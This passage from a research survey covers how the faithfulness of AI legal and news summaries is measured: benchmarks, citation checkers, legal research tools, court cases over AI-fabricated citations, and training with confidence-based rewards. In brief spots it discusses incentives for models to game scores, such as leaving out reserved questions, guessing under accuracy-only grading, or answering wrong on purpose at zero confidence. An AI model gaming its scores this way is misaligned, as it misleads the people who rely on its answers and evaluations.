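Usually, a person or an AI model first splits the summary into claims, each short enough to be true or false on its own. A checker, usually another AI model, then compares each claim with the source and marks it as supported or unsupported. The score is the fraction of claims marked as supported. The benchmark FActScore splits long answers into "atomic facts" in this way, as Taranukhin and Shwartz explain in *Position* (2026).

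The invented appeal can serve as a test. Suppose the judgment also contains a seventh sentence, "Harbour argues that its staff need not check email at weekends", and the court never returns to the point. A model writes this summary:

> Nobody at Harbour opened the email in time, and the court dismissed the appeal. The court said that a letter counts as soon as it arrives, and that Harbour's staff need not check email at weekends.

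| Claim in the summary | Status in the judgment | Lenient checker | Careful checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the email in time | Trial judge's finding | Supported | Supported |
| The court dismissed the appeal | Outcome | Supported | Supported |
| The court said that a letter counts on arrival | Dictum | Supported | Supported |
| The court said that staff need not check email at weekends | Party claim | Supported | Unsupported |

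The lenient checker looks only for matching content, so it finds all four claims in the judgment and scores the summary 100 percent. The careful checker also accounts for the words "Harbour argues" and scores it 75 percent. Both pass the claim about letters because the court did say it, but a customer who reads the summary will probably take that claim for law.

Splitting the summary into claims can remove information needed to check it. If the first step shortens the last claim to "Harbour's staff need not check email at weekends", it omits that the summary attributed this to the court, so the checker cannot test that attribution.

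The summary also leaves out the reserved question about text messages. Including it would not change the lenient checker's score of 100 percent, because the score covers only the claims a summary makes. Training a model to raise this score might teach it to leave out reserved questions, since mentioning one adds little to the score and risks an error.

Some benchmarks instead pass a summary only if the source supports everything in it, which gives much lower scores. If a model gets each claim right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, about 60 percent of its ten-claim summaries will have no errors. Scores from the two kinds of benchmark are therefore not comparable.

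### What the main benchmarks label

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test whether a model's answer is accurate with respect to a supplied document and detailed enough to satisfy the user. The requirement for detail prevents a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing, but a long answer can still omit a reservation stated in the document.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported results for a second version with improved AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74 percent, GPT-5 70 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 69 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 62 percent. GPT-5.1, though newer than GPT-5, scored only 50 percent. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

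Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard of *hallucination* rates, where a hallucination is anything in the output that the source does not support. It has since launched a larger and harder version to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On another Vectara leaderboard, which also covers question answering and descriptions of data, the 2025 rates ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21 percent for Qwen2.5 72B, with GPT-4o at 16 percent.

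FaithBench collects difficult summaries with human labels and is useful mainly for testing automatic checkers. Besides labels for plain errors, it has a "benign" label for unsupported additions that a reader would accept and a "questionable" label for cases where people might disagree.

None of these benchmarks reports a separate score for attribution or certainty. A good checker may well mark "the court ruled that the limit is fair" as unsupported when the source only assumes it, but the error counts the same as an invented date. Someone choosing a model to summarise court judgments can't tell from the model's total score which kind of mistake it makes.

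Another part of the FACTS suite, which tests answers to questions about images, offers a way to penalise omissions. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer must avoid contradictions and cover enough of the list. Cheng and colleagues set the pass mark for coverage at about half of the essential facts. For a judgment, the list could include "the court left text messages for another case", but that item would have to be compulsory, or an answer could pass without it. Their AI judge's coverage scores correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.64.

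A written list of the essential points would help an AI judge, since the models in *TriBench-Ko* often missed omissions when they had to work out those points themselves.

### Asking about certainty and attribution

The six questions about certainty described earlier come from *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (March 2026), which replaces the single question of whether a summary is faithful with thirty questions written by a language model. About half concern attribution or certainty. One of the thirty is whether the summary omits a qualifying condition, limitation or exception that changes the interpretation, which could detect the missing sentence about text messages.

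An AI judge scores the summary from 1 to 10 on each question. The program averages the scores within each of five groups of six questions. A small neural network, trained on human-labeled English examples, then uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

The researchers tested this on BBC news summaries in eight other languages. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on faithful summaries and accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing would score 50 percent. The same judge scored 70.1 percent when asked directly and 74.9 percent with the thirty questions. Results ranged from 65 percent in Amharic to 86 percent in Spanish.

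Those figures describe the final verdict, and the paper gives no separate detection rate for lost hedges or wrong attributions. Averaging could also hide a serious fault, since a summary that got 10 on five questions in a group and 1 on the sixth would still average 8.5 for the group. None of the questions covers whether a court needed to decide a point, so the remark about letters would probably still pass as law.

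### Checking legal citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI can find faulty citations in legal briefs. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by older language models about what real cases held. The AI systems could search the web and a free database of court opinions.

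The table shows the percentage of each kind of error found by GPT-5 and by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100 | 94 |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 100 | 84 |
| The quotation has altered words | 95 | 72 |
| The case does not support the statement | 83 | 66 |
| The page number is wrong | 53 | 4 |

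GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but raised far more false alarms. Of the passages GPT-5 flagged, 41 percent were faulty, compared with 76 percent for Claude Code. For every ten real errors, GPT-5 would find about eight and wrongly flag twelve other passages, while Claude Code would find about six and wrongly flag two. In ordinary briefs, which presumably contain fewer errors than the test, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

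In Liu and colleagues' figures, wrong page numbers were harder for five of the six systems to detect than misrepresented content. One reason is that free databases often lack the page numbers that lawyers cite. The figures therefore don't support their conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect.

Statements that the case doesn't support are the most relevant to a claim's status. One planted error broadened a ruling by changing "these rules" to "any private policies" in "these rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge". But most of the unsupported statements in the full set seem to come from the older language models rather than from edited briefs. Of those models' 300 statements, 258 were wrong, so a checker that rejected every one would have been right 86 percent of the time. The 83 percent in the table may therefore overstate how well GPT-5 detects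 subtler misreadings in a brief.

None of the five error types covers a dictum cited as a holding. If a brief cited *Reyes v. Harbour Storage* as holding that letters count on arrival, when the court had said so only in dictum, a checker looking for these errors could find the case, the page and the words, and pass the citation. The free database also doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a checker that relied on it could miss that a later court had overruled the case.

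### Summaries written for one side

A checker can find omissions if it starts from the judgment instead of the summary. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) used this approach in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* to check summaries of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments, half in criminal law and half in private law. They asked OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B for a plain summary of each judgment and for versions suited to a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side.

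AI models then listed the facts and the steps of legal reasoning in each judgment, labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked which items each summary included. Summaries for a party's lawyer generally contained fewer facts than plain summaries or those for a judge, but they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1's summaries for the defence averaged 670 words, about twice as long as its plain summaries.

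The facts kept in the summaries showed little slant. Cho and colleagues measured slant as the percentage of favourable items included minus the percentage of unfavourable ones. In criminal cases, summaries for the defence favoured the defendant by 1 or 4 points, depending on which AI model did the labelling. Plain summaries favoured the defendant by about 5 points with either labeller, more than the summaries written for the defence.

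The expected pattern was stronger in legal reasoning. Summaries for prosecutors leaned against the defendant by about 10 points, while those for the defence leaned against the defendant by about 3. Even this difference is uncertain, because the results varied considerably with the combination of models used.

Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than 20 percent of its prosecution summaries, to be favourable to the defence. They probably responded to emphasis and argument, which a count of included items can't measure.

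Much of this slant was requested in the prompts, which instructed the models to give a party's lawyer arguments that supported the client and to rebut likely counterarguments. Such a summary may be useful to the lawyer, but a colleague who later finds it in a file could mistake it for a neutral account. A faithfulness benchmark might not detect the slant, since the judgment can support every claim in a one-sided summary. Cho and colleagues leave changes in hedging and certainty to future research.

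### Judging a claim by its legal authority

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging each important claim in a legal answer together with the authority behind it and the context in which someone will use it. A claim is *warranted* if the source exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it. The failures they list include presenting a dictum or a dissent as controlling law.

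The main example is a person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The usual limit is 30 days, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" and citing the 30-day provision would therefore be wrong, even though the provision is real and on the right topic.

The same tests apply to this reply to a Harbour customer who plans to report damage by post: "Yes. In *Reyes v. Harbour Storage*, the court held that a letter counts as soon as it arrives."

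| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes |
| Does it support the statement about letters? | Yes, in sentence 5 |
| Does it apply in this context? | Yes, if her contract has the same clause and the same law governs it |
| Is it current? | Yes, if no later court or statute has changed the rule |
| Does it have the status claimed? | No, because the court's remark was a dictum |

The reply's only error is that it presents the court's remark as a decision. It would pass if it said, "The court remarked that a letter counts on arrival, but it did not need to decide that." The customer could still send a letter, but she would know that Harbour could dispute whether it counts on arrival.

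The proposal also covers how a system should respond when it lacks full support for an answer. The system might give a narrower answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false assumption or decline to answer. A blanket refusal loses credit if the law supports a partial answer.

One of the proposed measures gives more weight to mistakes that could cause more harm. It divides the total weight of the faulty claims by the total weight of all the claims in the answer. Suppose an answer makes two correct background claims, each with a weight of 1, and gets a deadline wrong, with a weight of 3. The weighted error is 3 divided by 5, or 60 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 33 percent. Like the ordinary average, this measure does not count omissions. Taranukhin and Shwartz add a separate measure of the share of expected claims that an answer includes.

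### The difficulty of the answer key

Taranukhin and Shwartz's labels can be hard to apply. They use "no address" for a source that discusses the topic without addressing the claim, and "unsettled" for a claim that no controlling source resolves. If a customer asks about text messages, both labels fit sentence 6 of the judgment. Two careful lawyers could choose different labels, so an answer key would need a rule for reserved questions.

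Lawyers also disagree about whether some statements are holdings or dicta, as they do with the rule about opened emails. Taranukhin and Shwartz want benchmarks to record disagreement about unsettled law instead of forcing a consensus. An answer key could record this disagreement by accepting either label for that rule, while still marking "held" as wrong for the remark about letters.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 questions in a narrow area of law would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and warn that hard questions could take longer. The benchmark's builders would also have to preserve the law as it stood on a fixed date and define legal status separately for each legal system. AI could suggest labels, but the proposal requires experts to confirm the high-risk labels because AI judges can make the same mistakes as the systems they grade.

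So far, Taranukhin and Shwartz have applied the labels only to 18 short answers that they wrote themselves, three for each of six questions, which yielded 42 claim-authority pairs. This shows that people can use the labels, but not how often real systems fail, and none of the six questions depends on a dictum. They plan to test real systems next, and accept that their proposal would be less urgent if its scores rarely changed which systems looked best or what seemed to be wrong with them.

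## Records of deployed systems: legal research tools, court filings and news assistants

Benchmarks test models under conditions that researchers choose. Lawyers often use AI through commercial research tools, and many people read the news through chatbots. In these products, a company decides which documents the model sees and how the answer looks. Some evidence about them comes from researchers who tested them. The rest comes from mistakes that somebody noticed after the output was in use, mostly in court.

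### Testing the tools that lawyers buy

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of commercial AI research tools for lawyers. The test covered Lexis+ AI, from the publisher LexisNexis, and two products from its rival Thomson Reuters: Ask Practical Law AI and AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw, a legal database. All three use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a collection of legal documents for passages related to the question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

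Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, so they could not later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law. Seventy depended on place or time, such as whether a later court had overruled a case. Twenty-two contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand between March and May 2024.

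They also scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing anything for its main points. It was accurate only if it was correct and its citations were valid. A fourth person relabelled 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels and agreed on 41 of them, or 85 percent (kappa 0.77).

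The table shows the results in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which cover much less than a database of cases and statutes.

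Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so a Westlaw answer had more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept its own rate of errors per word, about 26 percent of its answers would have contained an error. By this rough calculation, length accounts for around half of the difference in error rates between the two tools.

GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. But Magesh and colleagues had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with those of the tools. The comparison therefore doesn't show how readily GPT-4 would have admitted that a question was open without that instruction.

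### Wrong holding, wrong speaker, wrong court

Magesh and colleagues publish twenty examples of hallucinated answers, many of which get a statement's status wrong, but they don't give a separate rate for answers that misstate what a court decided.

Some answers gave the opposite of the holding. *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case from 1968, concerned a condition of sale that barred anyone from running a grocery store in a building. The trial court found the condition unenforceable, but the appeal court reversed that finding. Westlaw's tool described the condition as "potentially inequitable and unenforceable", which is close to the view the appeal court rejected. This kind of mistake is hard to catch because a reader can find support for the tool's sentence in the judgment.

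In other answers, the tool attributed one side's words to the court. *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) was a dispute over property in the online world Second Life. In its judgment, the court recounts that Linden, the maker of Second Life, "announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection" for what they created. Westlaw's tool kept most of these words but reported that the court had recognised that protection. A player who relied on the answer would think a judge had upheld these rights, when the passage shows only that the company had announced it would recognise them.

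Westlaw's tool made a similar mistake with a federal criminal statute. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had rejected a defendant's argument that the statute was unconstitutional, but the tool reported that the court had recognised it as unconstitutional.

All the systems also had trouble with the ranking of courts. According to Westlaw's tool, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska judgment did not cite the decision. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching a car for the driver's documents as good law, and supported it by citing the case that had overruled it. Ask Practical Law AI gave an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that discuss the change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

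Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first, adds citations afterwards and leaves out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep lawyers from citing bad cases also removes the citation that would have warned them about the rule.

Lexis+ AI also made the reverse mistake of presenting a settled question as open. When asked how closely an employer's retaliation must be linked to an employee's family or medical leave, it answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled. It then cited *Lapham v. Walgreen*, that court's most recent controlling decision, as one side of a disagreement with two older lower-court rulings, which could not outweigh it. A tool that counts opinions without ranking them by authority will find disagreement where the law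 is clear, and making it more cautious would not help.

The tools sometimes handled status well. One question assumed a six-year time limit for certain retaliation claims, based on a case in which the Supreme Court had found the statute ambiguous. Lexis+ AI corrected the assumption and cited the section as Congress later rewrote it. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a false assumption.

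Magesh and colleagues looked for the causes of these failures by comparing each wrong answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor searching contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. In 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, the model had reasoned badly, often from documents that seemed relevant. *Bragg* is an example, because the passage the tool cited names the right speaker. Better searching would not have prevented that error, but better reading of the passage might have. The researchers could not see inside the products, so these causes are informed guesses, and one answer can have several causes.

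### How far the 2024 figures still apply

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives a hallucination rate of 17 to 33 percent for research tools of this type, citing the 2025 law journal version of the study by Magesh and colleagues. That range is a poor estimate for today's tools. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the tests, and the models available now are far stronger. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, and they say that their rate does not estimate how often lawyers meet errors in ordinary use. Their examples are still more useful than their percentages, because they show mistakes that a tool can make even when it has the right document.

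Later results are more favourable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on legal research questions, and all four AI systems scored higher than the lawyers. The Westlaw and Lexis tools did not take part, and an overall score doesn't show how often a system misreads a holding. Tools that retrieve documents also still make errors, and UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision, as an example.

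### Real cases with false descriptions

The first AI errors that courts encountered were invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026), Fifth Circuit Chief Judge Elrod observes that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise. Three rulings from 2026 describe these errors.

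*Fletcher* began as an appeal against a penalty that a trial court had imposed on a lawyer for not investigating his client's claims. A colleague at his firm used AI to draft much or all of the reply brief. The appeals court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to real court decisions and the other, a supposed concession, to the opposing side's brief. One of the misstatements was that the Fifth Circuit had thrown out a penalty against lawyers in a 1983 case, when the court had upheld it.

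The firm had already won the appeal when the court dealt with these false descriptions. The court still fined the brief's author $2,500, partly because she had been evasive when it asked how the errors got into the brief.

In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina publicly reprimanded a government lawyer in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*. He testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The resulting brief cited three real appeals court decisions as support for barring the plaintiff from adding evidence to the official record. For example, it said that one had affirmed the "denial of extra-record evidence", but that case was about whether a court could review a particular agency opinion at all, and adding to the record never came up.

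Another error in *Fivehouse* closely resembles those that rewriting experiments measure. In a case about environmental law, the appeals court had written that review is "typically limited to the administrative record", then explained in the same sentence why environmental cases are different. The AI-drafted brief cited the case as "holding" that review "is limited" to the record. It dropped the hedge and turned a remark that introduces an exception into a ruling. The district court objected that the lawyer had at best misquoted the opinion, but did not mention the missing "typically".

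The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina also noted that the lawyer's legal contentions were valid, although the brief credited them to cases that had not established them. A test that graded only the legal conclusion would have passed the brief. It would have counted as hallucinated under both Magesh and colleagues' scoring and Taranukhin and Shwartz's proposal to judge a claim together with its authority.

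The third ruling shows how such an error can survive a correction. In January, the defendants in a Delaware case pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used AI, and he filed a corrected version. In the July order *Leiske v. Kidd*, Will (2026) found that the lawyer, who had insisted that his authorities "are real", had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have a personal financial stake in line with its interests. That principle does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using a company's money for personal benefit.

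The cited cases were real, which made the error harder to catch. While the false sentence was in quotation marks, anyone could have exposed it by searching the case for those words, but once it was paraphrased, a checker had to read the case.

The court's final decision came in November. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, writes that the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had relied on a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

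Apart from the dropped "typically" and the reversed outcome, most of the false statements in these briefs have no basis in the cited cases. They are good evidence that AI will confidently attribute an invented holding to a real case, but weaker evidence about whether a model given the judgment can tell a holding from a dictum, because it isn't clear that the AI had read the cases it described.

### Charlotin's database

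*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains, is the largest collection of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It has grown quickly.

| Date | Matters listed |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which adds that courts issued about 90 percent of those decisions in 2025. The last comes from the legal software vendor Vaquill, which counted 2,184 matters, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list grew steadily in 2026, by about five matters a day both before and after mid-May, compared with an average of fewer than two decisions a day in 2025. Charlotin can add older decisions at any time, so the dates when entries appeared are only a rough guide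 to when the errors happened.

A matter normally enters the list only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on content that AI made up. But Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and describes this as a judgment call. In one early entry, an Australian court said only that a man without a lawyer may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

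Not every entry in the database concerns a precedent. One is about a Brazilian lawyer who attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT to an election case. Most of the people listed may not be lawyers. When Elrod consulted the database in February, it held 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States, not counting judges or people representing themselves.

In an October 2026 count, 933 of 2,203 matters (42 percent) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common problem through December 2025, but misrepresented precedents were also frequent.

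One matter can involve several types of error, so the 42 percent is easy to misread. Charlotin tags *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case about invented decisions, with ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. If the October count follows these labels, *Mata* is among the 933, and the 42 percent would be the share of matters with at least one misrepresented authority. That share is larger than the share in which every cited case was real. The label "misrepresented" also covers a brief that states the opposite of a holding, one that treats a dictum as binding, and one that cites a case on an unrelated subject, so the count doesn't measure how often AI confuses what a court decided with what it only discussed.

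### What the court records leave out

A list of mistakes can't provide an error rate, because nobody records the filings in which AI described every case correctly. The 2,184 matters with mistakes would be over 4 percent of the total if lawyers and litigants had used AI in 50,000 filings, but about 0.04 percent if they had used it in five million. The number of mistakes can also rise while the tools improve, because more people use them.

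The records include only the errors that someone noticed. In *Leiske* the opposing lawyers caught the problem, and in *Fivehouse* the plaintiff did, but an opponent can easily miss most errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion by the company IBSpot.com where the authorities did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The judge waited for the other side's reply before acting, and that reply flagged one false quotation.

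Some errors are also easier to find than others. A one-minute search can show that a case was invented, but someone has to read and understand a real case to notice that it was described falsely. The records therefore probably undercount misstated holdings relative to invented cases. This is partly offset because a judge who finds one invented case is likely to read all the other citations closely. Inexpensive automatic checks, perhaps with the decision models that Demir tested, would reveal more errors, so the number of recorded matters could jump even in a year when lawyers made fewer mistakes.

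Some of the recorded errors are also partly or wholly human. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had AI, sometimes because they read carelessly and sometimes because they wanted a precedent to help their client. Liu and colleagues used briefs from before 2022 as a clean baseline, but they found clear typos even in those and had to add them to their answer key. In *Leiske*, AI supplied the false propositions, but a person decided to keep them without the quotation marks. Social Science Space reports that the particular model was not identified in most incidents. The tools named in the rest include ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, as well as the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis, but popular tools would appear on such a list even if they were unusually accurate.

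### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) avoids the main weakness of the court records because its assessors read good answers as well as bad ones. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They looked at accuracy, sourcing and context, and at whether each answer kept opinion separate from fact.

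They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31 percent of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25 percent. If the four assistants gave about equally many answers, the other three averaged around 17 percent, so the overall rate of 31 percent is a poor guide to any single assistant.

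The combined figure for "sourcing" does not separate missing attributions from misleading or incorrect ones. An answer with no source is hard to check, but one that credits a broadcaster with something it never reported is closer to the mistake in *Bragg*, because it lends a claim the authority of someone who did not make it.

When a news assistant presents opinion as fact, it makes the same kind of error as a legal tool that reports a party's claim as a court's finding. For example, "The minister says the plan will cut crime" becomes "The plan will cut crime". Journalists are well placed to spot this because they routinely keep such attributions in their own work. They also have some interest in the result, because the assistants compete with their employers for readers.

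## Training experiments

The evidence so far is about finished models. Some researchers have instead changed how they train models, using new rewards or examples, to see whether models can learn to admit doubt and report sources accurately.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

On most tests, "I don't know" earns a model the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models keep inventing facts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

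Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess. The same would be true if its chance were 1 percent. But if each wrong answer loses three points, a guess with a 20 percent chance earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so abstaining is better.

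More generally, if *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the cost of an error, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of one point therefore sets the threshold for answering at 50 percent, three points set it at 75 percent, and nine points at 90 percent. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of two points for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives three.)

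Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. To test this, they had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. With no scoring rule in the question, this check cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a one-point penalty for each error, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

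The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much today's models guess because of those scores. Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text, and would arise even if that text contained no mistakes.

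### Rewarding honest confidence

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence along with each answer and used a different reward:

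reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The table shows the rewards for an answer that has a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

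A model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

A model might still give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid a penalty. But that answer earns nothing, while an answer with a chance *p* of being right, honestly stated, earns *p*² on average, or 0.36 for the 60 percent answer. Some other proper scoring rules don't always discourage deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would average about −0.19, which is less than the zero a deliberate error would earn.

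Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. *Calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points. The last two columns give averages for six other sets of questions.

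| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, the error halved but remained large. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

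*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that such a reward gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee good calibration. One obstacle, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that training can reward only the confidence levels a model produces. If a model always states 90 percent, it never gets the higher reward that 40 percent would have earned.

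The model had to match the original answer even when the paragraphs containing the evidence were missing, so its best strategy was to guess and state low confidence, not to say that the remaining paragraphs left the question open. The experiment therefore differs from a test of whether a document settles a question, although the missing paragraphs make the two similar.

### Letting the user set the threshold

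Wu and colleagues tried to train one model to answer only when its confidence met a threshold stated in the prompt. A lawyer could then require it to be at least 90 percent sure, while someone playing a quiz could ask for its best guess. But the model made errors at about the same rate at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a standard training step. The algorithm samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of their spread.

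Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions. At a 50 percent threshold, a wrong answer loses one point, so the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. At a 90 percent threshold, it loses nine points, so the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0. After the subtraction and division, both sets of rewards become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The model therefore gets the same training signal at both thresholds.

Leaving out the division fixed this, but the large penalties at high thresholds then made training unstable. He and colleagues gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are all multiplied by the same positive number.

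As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 percent, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of 90. On a set of obscure factual questions, even the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell below the requested level by 37 points on average. Stating a threshold is therefore a useful way to control how readily a model answers, but it doesn't guarantee the requested accuracy.

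### Matching hedges to a model's own doubt

Most people express doubt in words rather than percentages. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose hedges that match how consistent their answers to a question are.

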